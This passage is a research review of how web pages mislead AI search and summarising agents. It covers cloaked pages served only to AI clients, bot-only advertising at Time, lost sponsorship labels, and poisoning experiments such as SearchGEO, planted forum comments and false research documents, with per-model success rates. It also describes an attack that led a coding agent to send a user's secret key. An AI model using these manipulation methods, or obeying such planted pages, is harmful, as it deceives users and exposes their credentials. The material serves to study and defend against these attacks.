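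The warning made the models slightly less favourable to the site in both conditions but barely changed the effect of the direction. One likely reason is that a sentence such as "our product suits small teams" looks like information, so a model can repeat it without obeying an instruction. The effect on everyday answers is probably smaller than seven points, because the researchers chose questions on which the directions would matter, and an agent that never opens the file would be unaffected.

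### Deceptive pages in tests and in the wild

In October 2025, the security company SPLX built a website for an invented designer, Zerphina Quortane. *OpenAI's new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025) reports that people saw an ordinary portfolio, while AI clients received a profile accusing the designer of sabotage and ethical violations. Atlas and other AI tools repeated the accusations, and neither ChatGPT nor Perplexity flagged the inconsistency. The false profile needed no instructions to the model because the tools used its claims as facts.

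SPLX also asked Atlas to score five invented job candidates. One candidate's site sent AI clients an inflated résumé, and Atlas gave that candidate the top score, 88 out of 100. When SPLX gave the same model the résumés that people would see, the candidate scored 26 and came last, while the other four scores stayed the same.

Zychlinski (2025), in *A Whole New World*, tested a more harmful version on Cursor, a programming agent. A technical documentation site sent agents a page asking them to authenticate with a secret key stored on the user's computer. The attack succeeded with all three models tested (Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro). The site could then hide the attack by sending the real documentation, so that the user received a normal answer.

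Both demonstrations are small, and neither includes a success rate over repeated trials. The models are also more than a year old. In CJR's tests, Atlas's visits looked like those of ordinary Chrome, so SPLX's rule may work only when Atlas reads pages in what SPLX calls its "retrieval mode". Still, the false profile shows that an attacker needs only a website, two versions of a page and a rule about names.

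Such pages seem to be rare on popular sites. Chen, Chen and Karray reviewed the suspicious text by hand and found only four sites that addressed AI systems in text missing from the browser's version. Two served documentation for programming agents, one served an introduction for AI readers, and the fourth, Time magazine, served agents sponsored text from a bank.

More sites, nineteen in all, addressed models in the Markdown versions that clients can request. Most pointed to a list of other pages, but three tried to influence the model. One company told AI assistants how to describe it and which categories not to put it in. Of 77 sites whose AI copies contained typical wording addressed to models, 76 sent the same text to browsers.

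The search could have missed the pages a careful attacker would be most likely to set up. A scam aimed at agents needs only one page that ranks for the right query, and that page need not be on a popular site. A server could also show its false page only to requests from an AI company's real IP addresses, which the researchers could not use. The finding is good evidence that established sites seldom show agents false pages, but weaker evidence about the obscure pages an agent might find through a search.

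### Decoy pages for unwanted crawlers

Cloudflare offers site owners a form of cloaking as a defence. Its *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) describes a system that adds hidden links to a site's pages when it suspects an unauthorised AI crawler. The links lead to a series of AI-generated pages on unrelated subjects. The crawler spends time and computing power on these pages while human visitors see nothing unusual.

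Site owners have practical reasons to show agents a different page. At a July 2025 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, two BBC employees reported that bots made about 23% of requests to bbc.com, despite rules against them in robots.txt. Needham and Craig (2025) add in *Web Bot Authentication Use Cases* that some bots overwhelm smaller servers, and that others present the BBC's work directly and send few readers back to the BBC.

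Cloudflare argues that blocking such bots prompts their operators to try another disguise, whereas a decoy doesn't reveal that the site has noticed the bots. Decoys also help identify bots, since a person is very unlikely to follow four hidden links in a row. To avoid spreading misinformation, the company fills the decoys with real scientific facts unrelated to the protected site.

Accurate decoys could still mislead a summariser. An agent that followed one from the local newspaper's site might credit the newspaper with an article about cell biology that it never published. The risk seems small for an agent that opens one article and stops, because the article stays in place. According to Cloudflare's *AI Labyrinth* documentation, bots that respect no-crawl instructions will also ignore the links. An agent that explores a site for a user without checking for such instructions is more exposed.

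### Signed identity

If a site refuses an agent because it can't verify the name, a digital signature can help. *Web Bot Auth* is a draft standard that lets an agent sign its requests. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the steps:

1. The agent's operator creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and publishes the matching public key at a web address.
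2. The agent uses the private key to sign a request, and includes the signature, its expiry time and the address of the public key.
3. The server fetches the public key, or uses a stored copy, and checks the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the site applies its own policy, which may be to serve the page, limit the agent or refuse it.

An impostor can copy the name ChatGPT-User, but can't create a valid new signature without the private key. The signature doesn't depend on a network address, so small developers who rent servers could build a reputation without buying address ranges. Someone who captures a signature may be able to reuse it on the same site until it expires, and the draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours.

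Companies began using the system before the standard was finished. In August 2025, Cloudflare announced a category of signed agents, with ChatGPT agent among its first four members (Lee, *The age of agents*). Amazon's cloud business set its firewall to allow verified agents automatically (AWS, 2025), while Akamai lets its customers allow, delay, challenge or block them. Adoption is still partial. According to *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*, Google signs only some requests from its Google-Agent client and advises sites to keep checking addresses as well.

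A valid signature proves only that someone with the right key signed the request. Meunier and Major say it doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether the site has authorised the request. Signing is also voluntary, so an unsigned request may come from a person, an honest agent or a scraper. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) suggests that the web could split into two tiers, with anonymous agents getting less access, and Nottingham reports fears that new bots would then struggle to compete with established ones.

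The larger gap for a summariser is that a site that has verified an agent's identity still proves nothing about the page it sends back. Reliable identification could even make cloaking more precise. Meunier and Major list serving bots different content as one use of the system, and a dishonest site could use the agent's identity to send a false page only to a verified ChatGPT agent.

### Comparing two copies

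An agent can look for cloaking by requesting the page again as an ordinary browser and flagging text that appears only in the copy it received as an agent. Chen, Chen and Karray recommend this check for answer engines. It would probably have exposed SPLX's false profile, because that server used the client's name to determine which page to send.

The full method for one agent requests each page four times, once as the agent and three times as a browser. An answer based on ten pages would need 40 requests, which would slow the answer and add to the load that site owners complain about. A version with only two requests per page would raise many false alarms on pages that change often, so the check is better suited to important claims or unfamiliar sites than to every page.

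Both requests must also use the same kind of client, because a static and a rendered fetch of the same page can differ without any cloaking. But if both fetches are static, or both come from the same data centre, the site can recognise the second as automated and send the false page again. A request from the user's own browser and home connection would be harder to recognise, though the page it returns might include personal details that the agent's copy lacks.

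The comparison also requires the second request to hide its connection to the agent. That conflicts with the purpose of signed identity, and a site owner who has refused AI clients could reasonably object. An agent could limit the conflict by making the second request only after the site has served it a page under its own identity, and by using the browser's copy only as a check.

A text comparison doesn't cover images, and it misses a link that has a new destination but the same wording. It also can't expose a false report that the site sends to everyone.

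## How do sponsored pages enter summaries?

A sponsored article can mislead an agent even when the agent receives the same page as human readers. A person may notice the word "Sponsored" beside the headline, but the agent's tools can remove that label before the model reads the text.

### Kinds of commercial text

A *labelled sponsored article* is one that an advertiser has paid for and the publisher openly marks as paid. An *advertorial* is paid promotion made to look like journalism, often with a weak, hidden or missing label. A *self-promotional list* is a ranking of the best products of some kind, published by a company that sells one of them. An assistant's operator can also blend advertisements into the assistant's answers, but those don't come from a web page. Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) try to detect such advertisements automatically in *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across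 Advertising Styles*.

Many product reviews are harder to classify as sponsored or independent because they contain *affiliate links*, which earn the site a fee when a reader buys something. The maker may not have paid for the review, but the site still has a financial incentive to encourage a purchase.

Agents often cite sponsored pages. Rijo (2026), in *86% of AI best-product answers cite a commercial source, GetCited finds*, reports on an analysis of 106,758 citations in AI answers. Of the cited pages, 25.4% disclosed affiliate or paid ties, and 86% of the answers cited at least one such page. GetCited sells placements in articles, so it benefits if companies believe that these pages matter. The 25.4% figure combines affiliate reviews with paid articles and excludes pages that hide their ties. According to Pachal (2026), in *Sponsored labels in AI answers miss the bigger trust problem*,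 AI answers almost never include these disclosures.

### Advertorials behind the ads on news sites

The largest study of advertorials is *Paid to Look Like Truth*, by Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026). They chose 450 news sites from the rankings for 59 countries, with monthly visits per site ranging from about 150,000 to 3.6 billion. Between October 2024 and February 2025, they visited every site five times from each of three locations, two in the EU and one in the United States. On each visit they loaded the homepage and five other pages, collected the ads, and followed the ads' links. They gathered 186,124 ad addresses, which led to about 11,000 different pages.

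The study counts only *problematic* advertorials. To qualify, a page had to look like an advertorial, with features such as customer testimonials, a comment section or one of 103 typical disclaimer phrases, and a classifier trained on data from security and reputation services had to rate its domain as suspicious. In a hand-labelled sample of 731 pages, every page the method flagged was an advertorial, but it found only 60% of the advertorials, so the prevalence figures are minimums.

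From any one location, 35% to 37% of the news sites showed at least one ad for a problematic advertorial. From at least one of the three locations, 193 of the 450 sites (43%) did, including the Guardian, Euronews and CNN. The rate was about 23% for sites based in Europe, 42% in North America and 43% in Asia. Two advertising networks, Taboola and Outbrain, served around 95% of the ads. Health products and services were the subject of 44.5% of the advertorial domains, compared with 6% of ordinary ads.

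Most of these pages disclose somewhere that they are advertisements, but their design makes the disclosure easy to miss. Papadogiannakis and colleagues call such design choices *dark patterns*. Many of these patterns would not affect an agent that reads plain text, because they depend on how the page looks.

| Feature of the disclosure | Finding | Likely effect on an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Short banner, such as "Advertorial" | The median banner is at the very top of the page | Likely to be kept if it is ordinary text |
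| Full disclaimer | The median disclaimer is 96% of the way down | Lost if the tool removes footers or truncates the page |
| Colour | 42% of disclaimers have less contrast than accessibility guidelines require | None |
| Type size | 69% of banners and disclaimers are smaller than the page's median text | None |
| Wording | Disclaimers need an eighth- or ninth-grade reading level, the main text a fifth- or sixth-grade one | Probably little |

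An agent may be better placed than a person to detect the disclaimer if it receives the whole text, but if it receives only the first part, it gets the sales pitch without the disclaimer.

The advertorials contain more text than news articles but less than a quarter as much code, so they would easily pass the length check that best detected failed downloads in Zhang's tests. Some domains show an unrelated business or an error on their homepage and keep the advertorials at other addresses, which would mislead a tool that classifies a site by its homepage. Papadogiannakis and colleagues also found invented authors, and identical comment threads on several sites selling weight-loss products.

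The 35% figure does not measure how often summarisers read advertorials, because the study reached the pages by following ads, whereas an agent would usually arrive through a search result. The study also left out sponsored articles that news outlets publish on their own sites. An agent is more likely to mistake these for reporting because they have the outlet's web address.

### How a label disappears

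Suppose the local newspaper runs an article paid for by a ferry company while the Mill Street Bridge is closed. This is a shortened version of the page's code, with the payment disclosed in three places:

```html
<style>
  .story::before { content: "Paid for by Riverside Ferries"; }
</style>
<article>
  <img src="badge.png" alt="">
  <h1>Commuters find a faster way past the bridge</h1>
  <div class="story">
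    <p>The ferry takes nine minutes and costs less
    than parking, regular passengers say.</p>
  </div>
</article>
<aside>This article is an advertisement.</aside>
```

In a browser, a reader sees a badge with the word "Sponsored", then the headline, the name of the ferry company, the story, and a notice at the side. A typical extraction tool might reduce the page to this:

```text
# Commuters find a faster way past the bridge

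The ferry takes nine minutes and costs less
than parking, regular passengers say.
```

The word "Sponsored" was part of an image that had no text description for the tool to keep. The company's name was in the style rules that tell a browser how to draw the page, and extraction tools discard those rules. Loading the page in a browser before extracting the text may not recover the name either, because the usual way of copying a page's visible text leaves out words that the style rules add. The notice was in an element meant for side content, which tools often remove along with menus and related links.

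The summariser might then write that, according to the newspaper, commuters are finding the ferry faster than the detour. A citation checker would pass this sentence because the link works and the fetched text supports it, but the user would wrongly believe that a journalist had talked to those commuters.

A tool that converts the entire page would keep the side notice, and one that keeps image descriptions would keep the word "Sponsored" if the publisher had written it in the badge's empty description field. Publishers can also mark paid links for search engines with the attribute `rel="sponsored"`, but Markdown's link format has no place for it.

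Companies seldom put advertising notices on their own sites, so a self-promotional list usually has no label for an extraction tool to remove. If Riverside Ferries publishes "The seven best ways to cross the river" on its own site and ranks its ferry first, nobody has paid for the placement. Even if the tool keeps every word, the only clue is that the site's owner also sells the top-ranked product. A person may notice the ferry company's logo above the list, but an agent has to compare the web address with the recommendation. GetCited's count of disclosures would miss most such lists because they have no notice to count.

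### Time's advertisements for AI agents

Some publishers now sell advertising that only machines receive. In June 2026, Time magazine began converting its web pages into Markdown copies for AI clients with the help of Mobian, an advertising technology firm. Time's chief operating officer, Mark Howard, said at an event that month that people visit the usual site while bots get a stripped-down version (Ponsford, 2026, *Time and Axios turn AI prominence into advertising revenue*). Time started placing advertisements in those copies on 28 July, according to The Media Copilot's *What TIME learned from a month of selling ads to bots* (2026).

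Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents* names Ally Bank and the Project Management Institute, a professional association, among the first buyers of these ads. Mobian turns a brand's brief into an ad made up of questions and answers, which the client approves. Time places at most one of these ads on a page, charges a premium, and can target them by subject or date. Mobian then puts the same questions to AI search engines and scores how visible the brand is in the answers and how favourably and accurately they describe it.

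Lane (2026), in *How Time Serves Ads to AI Agents*, examined one of the Ally advertisements. The advertisement opens with a line identifying it as sponsored content, followed by a description of the bank, two tables of facts with a column for sources, and a list of claims about the brand. It then presents seven questions with answers, a second copy of these in a machine-readable format, and regulatory disclaimers. The questions, such as "What online banks have no ATM fees?", resemble what someone would ask an assistant, and each answer names Ally first. Marketing Brew's *Some companies are using ads to influence AI agents* adds that a notice marks the end of the advertisement.

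On about a quarter of the pages he fetched, Lane found an advertisement between the headline and the article. It took up 41% to 70% of the text on those pages. A tool that truncated such a page would keep the advertisement and cut the article. The advertisement's source links start at a time.com address and pass through two redirects to Ally's website, so an agent that cited one would show its user a link that seems to lead to Time.

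### How outsiders confirmed it

Lane, who writes the blog API Evangelist, published his tests on 3 August. Two days later, the software developer Vincent Schmalbach published his own. Both requested the same pages under different client names and compared the responses.

| Name in the request | Lane, after correcting his results | Schmalbach |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | HTML, 264 KB | HTML, 303 KB |
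| Googlebot | The same HTML | The same HTML |
| ClaudeBot, PerplexityBot, OAI-SearchBot | Markdown | Markdown, 13 KB |
| GPTBot, ChatGPT-User | Markdown | Refused with status 406 |
| Common Crawl's and Meta's crawlers | Refused with status 406 | Not reported |

Schmalbach (2026), in *TIME Is Serving AI Bots a Different Website, With Ads Built In*, found no advertisement in the ordinary health article he tested, but found one for Ally in a list of inventions and one for the Project Management Institute in the business section. The HTML that people receive for those pages did not contain "Ally Bank" or "Mobian". A user who opened the cited page to check a claim about the bank would therefore not find the advertisement it came from.

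The two testers disagree about GPTBot and ChatGPT-User, probably because of an error that Lane had already found in his own work. He first requested pages with curl, a command-line program, and the server refused GPTBot, ChatGPT-User and Claude-User. He concluded that Time was blocking training crawlers and live requests from users, and selling advertising aimed only at crawlers that build search indexes. When he sent the same names from a Python program, all three received the Markdown and the advertisements.

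Lane changed the other details of the request, but none of them explained the difference, so he attributes the refusals to the fingerprint that curl leaves when it opens an encrypted connection. The server seems to reject a client that gives a bot's name but connects like a script, though it accepted curl under Chrome's name. "I was measuring curl," Lane writes, and he recommends repeating any such test with a second, unrelated program. Schmalbach interpreted the refusals as Time's policy towards each bot, as Lane had at first.

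MarTech's *Time's AI-only ads may be marketing's next frontier* reports that The Register replicated the main result with tools that imitate crawlers. Chen, Chen and Karray's October survey of cloaking also found Time serving a bank's sponsored text. These testers were all impersonating bots, but Howard's own account leaves little doubt that real bots receive the ads too.

Lane also found that the server's behaviour did not match Time's llms.txt file, which allows only OpenAI, Perplexity and two other companies. The server sent Markdown and advertisements to every Anthropic client he imitated. Howard describes a list of about 70 permitted agents. The published file is therefore a misleading guide to who receives the advertisements.

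### The dispute over the advertisements

Howard and Mobian argue that AI companies want reliable information about brands and that the advertisements supply it openly. The advertiser approves the facts, and a label names the advertiser, though no policy requires a label. Howard calls the format the "most transparent and cleanest way" to give a crawler this information. Time also needs the money, since on most days it gets more visits from bots than from people, and bots don't look at ordinary ads. Jonah Goodhart, Mobian's chief executive, explained the appeal to buyers by telling Digiday that an ad shown to a person influences one person, while changing what ChatGPT tells people about a brand could influence all its users.

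Perplexity, which has a licensing deal with Time, rejected the idea within two weeks. Guaglione (2026), in *Perplexity blocks Time's ads served to AI agents, calling them 'deceptive'*, reports that the company stopped the advertisements from influencing its search index and warned that it could lower the reputation scores of publishers that use them. Digiday describes the underlying concern as users being unable to tell whether an answer reflects a publisher's reporting or a client's brief. Howard later said that Time had shown Perplexity the two versions side by side and had not changed its own position. He added that Perplexity's crawlers had not slowed down.

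Lane accepts that the label is more than advertisers usually volunteer but doubts that it will survive processing. Many retrieval systems divide pages into *chunks*, short passages stored and searched separately. Suppose a system cuts a 20 KB advertisement into ten chunks of 2 KB. The opening label is in the first chunk and the closing notice is in the last. The other eight contain only the advertiser's claims, stored under a time.com address. If a user asks which banks offer early direct deposit, the system may retrieve one of those eight, and the model writing the answer may never receive the label that Time included on the page.

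Pachal asked Howard why a model that could cleanly separate the advertisement from the journalism wouldn't discard the advertisement. If models did that, advertisers would get very little for what they pay Time. They benefit most when a model repeats their claims regardless of the label.

Nobody has yet shown that the advertisements change answers. Ally's results will be especially hard to interpret because the bank would probably have stayed near the top of AI assistants' mentions without its advertisement. *The machine-readable brand* (Umoh, 2026) cites data from the analytics company Scrunch in which AI assistants already mentioned Ally more than any other bank in every month from January 2025 to July 2026.

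Howard thinks models retain what they collect, because some Time articles get more visits from AI services than citations. But the gap could also arise if Time's figures miss some citations, or if the services answer from stored copies of pages. Stored copies would still benefit the advertiser, since one crawler visit could affect many later answers.

The market is growing nonetheless. Time had held more than 30 meetings with interested brands by late October, according to Le Fil IA's *Pourquoi les éditeurs ajoutent des publicités invisibles destinées aux agents IA* (2026), a machine-written summary of reporting by The Information. Another firm, Oasy, is building a similar product for other publishers, according to The Media Copilot's *Can publishers sell ads to bots?* (2026).

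### Do models discount sponsored content?

The best-known evidence is *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, often called the ACES study, by researchers at Columbia and Yale. In this randomised experiment, AI agents chose among products that varied in whether they had a "sponsored" tag or an "overall pick" badge. *AI Agents Penalise Sponsored Content. Now What?*, a post on Findcraft's company blog, reports that for Claude, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the tag reduced a product's chance of selection by 11% to 21%, and the badge increased it by 99% to 326%.

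For a product that agents would otherwise choose 10% of the time, these changes work out as follows:

| Mark on the product | Chance of selection (%) |
|---|---|
| "Sponsored" | 7.9 to 8.9 |
| None | 10 |
| "Overall pick" | 19.9 to 42.6 |

The models reacted to the label, but far less than to praise. This matters for advertorials, which are designed to make a paid message look like an independent recommendation. If models treat a reviewer's "best overall" as they treated the badge, a company gains much more from an apparent endorsement than it loses by disclosing an advertisement.

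The experiment's results for shopping pages may well not apply to news articles. A shopping page puts a short tag beside each product, whereas a news article may have one label above two thousand words. The experiment also used models well behind today's. Digiday noted in July that it was still unclear whether language models treat advertisements differently from editorial content. The nearest evidence is Chen, Chen and Karray's test of llms.txt files, in which a site's own advice on how to describe it had a small effect on answers.

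A direct test would compare a model's recommendations across three versions of the same article: one with a label in the text, one with the label only in an image, and one with no label. It should also vary the distance between the label and the passage the model uses, since Time's design seems weakest on that point.

### Does concealment pay?

If agents penalise products with a "sponsored" tag, honest advertisers lose out to those who hide the payment. In the ACES results, the same product did better without the tag, which supports this when the products are otherwise equal. Perplexity's response is also consistent with this, since it threatened a publisher that had announced its advertisements and clearly marked them. The markers also made the advertisements easy to find and block, whereas an unmarked article with the same claims would have been much harder to detect.

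But without a labelled advertisement, an advertiser often has no place on the page at all. Suppose an advertisement doubles the number of answers in which a model considers a bank, and the label then cuts the bank's chance of selection by 21%. The bank still gets 2 × 0.79 = 1.58 times as many recommendations as it would without the advertisement, though fewer than it would if the advertisement were unlabelled. A publisher caught hiding payments also risks losing its readers' trust. Pachal cites a survey in which two-thirds of readers had felt deceived on learning that an article or video was sponsored.

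Publishers also had an incentive to conceal sponsorship before AI. Papadogiannakis and colleagues cite a study of 800 adults in which only 9% recognised an advertisement in the style of an article, and those who did trusted the publisher less. With agents, a publisher can satisfy the rules for people while avoiding the penalty from models, by putting "Sponsored" in an image that human readers can see but most extraction tools drop. This can also happen unintentionally, as the ferry article would have had the same effect if its designer had just preferred the look of a badge.

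### Disclosure rules and machine readers

Existing disclosure rules concern what consumers can notice. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, as Papadogiannakis and colleagues quote it, allows publishers to disclose payment "by images or sounds clearly identifiable by the consumer". An image badge can therefore meet the requirement but be lost when the page's text is extracted. US guidelines call for disclosures close to where users will look first, but users don't look at Markdown copies made for bots.

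A regulator could still object that the person reading the AI's answer is a consumer misled by an undisclosed advertisement. It would then have to decide who was responsible, since Time attached a label and the assistant's software may have dropped it. With search engines, the main deterrent has been that Google removes sites that show its crawler something different from what people see. Time avoids removal by giving Googlebot the same page as people. Lane expects any equivalent rule from the AI companies to arrive without notice.

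Rijo (2026), in *United bans AI agents from bookings as Brussels targets paid AI picks*, reports an EU proposal of November 2026 that covers disclosure of paid AI picks and includes fines of up to 6% of a company's global turnover. A rule aimed at assistants that take payment for recommendations might not cover one that repeats a publisher's advertisement without being paid.

Pachal doubts that labels in answers would help much, because users might think the AI company had been paid, and because nearly every shopping answer would need a label if affiliate reviews counted. He compares an assistant to a hired researcher, who reads the brochures, takes into account who wrote them and gives an opinion. He thinks a system that can solve hard mathematical problems can probably also judge the motives behind a brand's own web page. That may be right when the page is plainly the brand's own, but a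 model given the stripped-down ferry article sees only a newspaper's address and a story about satisfied passengers, with nothing to identify the story as promotional.

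## Can a few planted pages change an answer?

Anyone can publish a false web page without paying for space on a newspaper's site. Suppose a user asks an agent for the best app for getting around the Mill Street Bridge closure. The agent finds a review site, a forum thread and a local news page that all recommend an app called RiverHop, and all three were written by the app's owner. The pages contain no instructions to the agent, but it treats them as evidence and recommends RiverHop in its own words, with links.

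Marketers already sell help with this kind of influence, called *generative engine optimisation* (GEO). It means writing or editing pages so that AI answers are more likely to use them, much as search engine optimisation aims for a higher rank. A company can do this with true statements, but Chen and colleagues point out in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* that the same services also make it cheaper to get a false page in front of an agent.

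### Found, cited and believed

A planted page can affect an answer only if the agent's search returns it. The agent may then *cite* the page, by linking to it, or *endorse* its claim, by presenting the claim as true or recommending the product. Either can happen without the other, since an agent can link to a page in order to dispute it, or repeat a claim without a link. If an agent never endorses the claim without having found the page, the overall risk is a product:

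share of answers that endorse the claim = share of runs that retrieve the page × share of those runs that endorse the claim

If one search in five returns the RiverHop pages and the agent relies on them half the time, 10% of answers recommend the app. In most laboratory tests, researchers add the false page to the search results. These tests measure how often an agent relies on a false page it has received. That rate is always at least as high as the share of users who would get a false answer.

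### SearchGEO

Chen and colleagues measured endorsement with a test called SearchGEO. They wrote 44 questions, eleven each on health, finance, law and consumer technology, and paired each with an invented product or service for the attacker to promote. A *proxy*, a program between the agent and the search service, answered the agent's searches with saved Google results. For an attack, it replaced the top result or the top three with planted pages.

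Each of 13 models answered every question seven times, once with clean results and once under each of six attacks, for a total of 308 cases per model, 264 of them attacks. GPT-5.4-mini wrote the planted pages, and people edited them to remove signs of machine writing. GPT-5.4-mini also judged the answers, counting a recommendation as a success for the attacker even if it came with a caveat such as "consult a professional". In the 572 clean runs, no model recommended an invented product.

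| What the attacker planted | Average success (%) | Highest for any model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to the model, hidden in the page's code | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| A false fact, hidden in the same places | 2.4 | 18.2 |
| A false snippet for a neutral page | 1.2 | 4.5 |
| One page from a forged authority, such as an invented journal | 14.2 | 27.3 |
| False agreement: three pages of different kinds that don't mention each other | 24.8 | 72.7 |
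| Citation chain: a forged authority, a review that cites it, and a forum post that cites both | 37.2 | 75.0 |

The attacks that looked most like good evidence worked best. Even among the hidden texts, a false fact misled Gemini 3 Flash eight times as often as an instruction did. Chen and colleagues argue that safety training has taught models to refuse instructions they find in pages, but a forged study contains no instructions.

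The differences between models were just as large:

| Model | All six attacks (%) | Forged authority (%) | False agreement (%) | Citation chain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4 | 27.3 | 72.7 | 65.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.8 | 25.0 | 45.5 | 75.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2 | 18.2 | 52.3 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1 | 22.7 | 34.1 | 61.4 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4 | 25.0 | 29.5 | 45.5 |
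| Qwen3.6 Plus | 14.4 | 13.6 | 29.5 | 40.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5 | 18.2 | 27.3 | 29.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.1 | 11.4 | 9.1 | 31.8 |
| Grok 4.3 | 7.6 | 6.8 | 9.1 | 29.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 7.2 | 9.1 | 2.3 | 29.5 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 6.4 | 6.8 | 9.1 | 22.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.8 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In all four model families with more than one model, the cheaper models did worse than the larger one. A company that switches to a cheaper model to save money may therefore make its answers easier to manipulate, without any warning to its users. Claude Sonnet had a perfect score, but with no failures in 264 independent cases, a true failure rate of about 1% would still be plausible.

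The most robust models seem to resist in different ways. Claude Sonnet often flagged the planted pages as possibly coordinated and answered from the remaining ones. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 1.4 searches per question and probably relied more on its training. DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 4.9 searches, the most of any model, and still endorsed the attacker's product in 9.1% of the attacks.

An attack can also change an answer without winning a recommendation. Chen and colleagues had the judge score, from 0 to 1, how far each answer had moved from a reference answer towards the attacker's claim. They then subtracted the score of the same model's clean answer. Of the citation-chain attacks that failed, 15% still moved the answer by at least 0.3. This happened to Claude Sonnet in 8 of its 264 cases.

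Asking a model to review its own answer may not reveal the manipulation. On the consumer technology questions, models gave their own manipulated answers an average credibility score of 0.61, while an outside model that had no information about the attack gave them 0.30.

### Why three sources beat one

Chen and colleagues varied the number of planted pages on Gemini 3 Flash. The attack succeeded in 39% of cases with one source, 55% with two distinct sources that agreed and 77% with three. Repeating one forged authority's page made almost no difference. Rank had no clear effect. Three agreeing pages succeeded in 77% of cases at the top of the results, 64% in the middle and 77% at the bottom, and chance could explain the differences.

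Believing several sources over one is usually sensible because independent sources are unlikely to make the same mistake. If one reviewer in five would wrongly praise a bad app, three independent reviewers would all do so only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But if the app's owner wrote all three reviews, they are no better evidence than one. The model has to judge from the text alone whether the authors are independent, and different site names, writing styles and bylines are easy to invent. Copies of one page don't seem independent because they visibly share a source. Search rank may affect a model less than a person because the model receives all the results together, whereas people tend to click near the top.

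SearchGEO assumes that the agent finds the attacker's pages. The proxy always returned them for the agent's first search, while a real attacker's pages would have to compete with every other page on the subject. If the RiverHop pages appeared in one in fifty searches, false agreement's 73% success rate on Gemini 3 Flash would mean false recommendations in about 1.5% of answers.

### Comments on pages that agents already read

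An attacker can avoid competing for search rankings by adding text to a page that already ranks well. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, examined this risk on sites where users can contribute, such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. They put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open-source research agents and recorded which pages the agents retrieved and cited. For two commercial agents, they could see only the citations.

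| Agent | User-generated share of retrieved links (%) | User-generated share of citations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 16.7 | 16.9 |
| STORM | 18.7 | 18.6 |
| OmniThink | 23.4 | 18.9 |
| Gemini Deep Research | not visible | 12.1 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | not visible | 0.4 |

These agents split a question into many searches, but the searches often led back to the same few pages. For each open-source agent, at least 10 of the 11 topics had a user-generated page that came up for more than one question. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 questions comparing products. The searches are mostly variations on one subject and go to the same search engine, and a long discussion thread can match nearly every phrasing. On subjects like cancelling an internet contract, these threads may also be the most useful pages available.

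Zhang and colleagues then simulated an edit without changing anything on the live web. Whenever an agent's search returned the most frequently retrieved user page on a topic, their software inserted about 13 words into that page's snippet to promote an invented product or service. If the search didn't return the page, the software left the results unchanged.

| Agent | Retrieved the altered page (%) | Cited it (%) | Named the invented product (%) | Named it, among runs that retrieved the page (%) |
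|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6 | 60.6 | 30.7 | 50.6 |
| STORM | 76.2 | 55.2 | 37.1 | 48.6 |
| OmniThink | 57.4 | 34.4 | 21.7 | 37.8 |

The paper's abstract gives 38% to 51% as the share of reports that cite the planted text. In the results, that range appears in the last column, so the share of all reports that named the product was 22% to 37%. Naming is also a looser standard than SearchGEO's, because a report that warned readers against the product would count as naming it.

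In a further test, the agents received whole Reddit threads with a longer planted passage at the end. The passage made up between 0.5% and 4% of the retrieved text, but when agents received it, 30% to 53% of their reports named the product. The results also varied by subject, with agents readily mentioning an invented alternative to a roadside assistance club but seldom an unknown cryptocurrency.

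All three agents used GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, so current products may resist better. Zhang and colleagues also chose the target pages using the agents' search records, which an outsider would have to estimate. A test on 460 questions about medical supplements gave lower rates. The altered text reached the agent in 21.5% of runs, and 10% of the reports named a compound that does not exist. Zhang and colleagues chose supplements because moderators of Reddit supplement forums had read about an early draft of the paper and said people were already attempting such manipulation there.

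Simple detectors did not help. A filter that flags text to which a language model assigns low probability would tend to keep the planted sentences and discard real users' comments, because the planted sentences were more fluent. Comparing a report with a clean one also failed, because the attack changed only a sentence or two. Removing all user-generated pages prevented the attack and lowered Co-STORM's quality score only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, though that score may not reflect the loss of first-hand advice.

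### False research

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would adopt false conclusions, rather than product recommendations, which are partly a matter of opinion. The researchers took 100 research tasks, wrote a false conclusion for each, and had a model produce documents supporting it. The documents came in four styles, from research paper to social media post, and were presented as coming from institutions of high, medium or low authority. After filtering, 5,933 documents remained.

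Two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each did the tasks with three different models. No report reached the false conclusion without planted documents, but an average of 54.7% did when one was planted. A report counted only if it presented the conclusion as its own rather than just mentioning it.

| What varied | Reports that adopted the false conclusion (%) |
|---|---|
| Number of documents: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 54.7, 59.5, 61.0, 60.3, 58.3 |
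| Claimed authority: high, medium, low | 61.0, 57.7, 46.2 |
| Style: paper, blog, news article, social media post | 61.0, 53.0, 44.0, 37.5 |
| Time of arrival: before the research, during it, just before writing | 40.5, 44.2, 85.5 |

The last row suggests that agents had a chance to correct the error when they did more research afterwards. They almost never rejected a false document that arrived just before they started writing.

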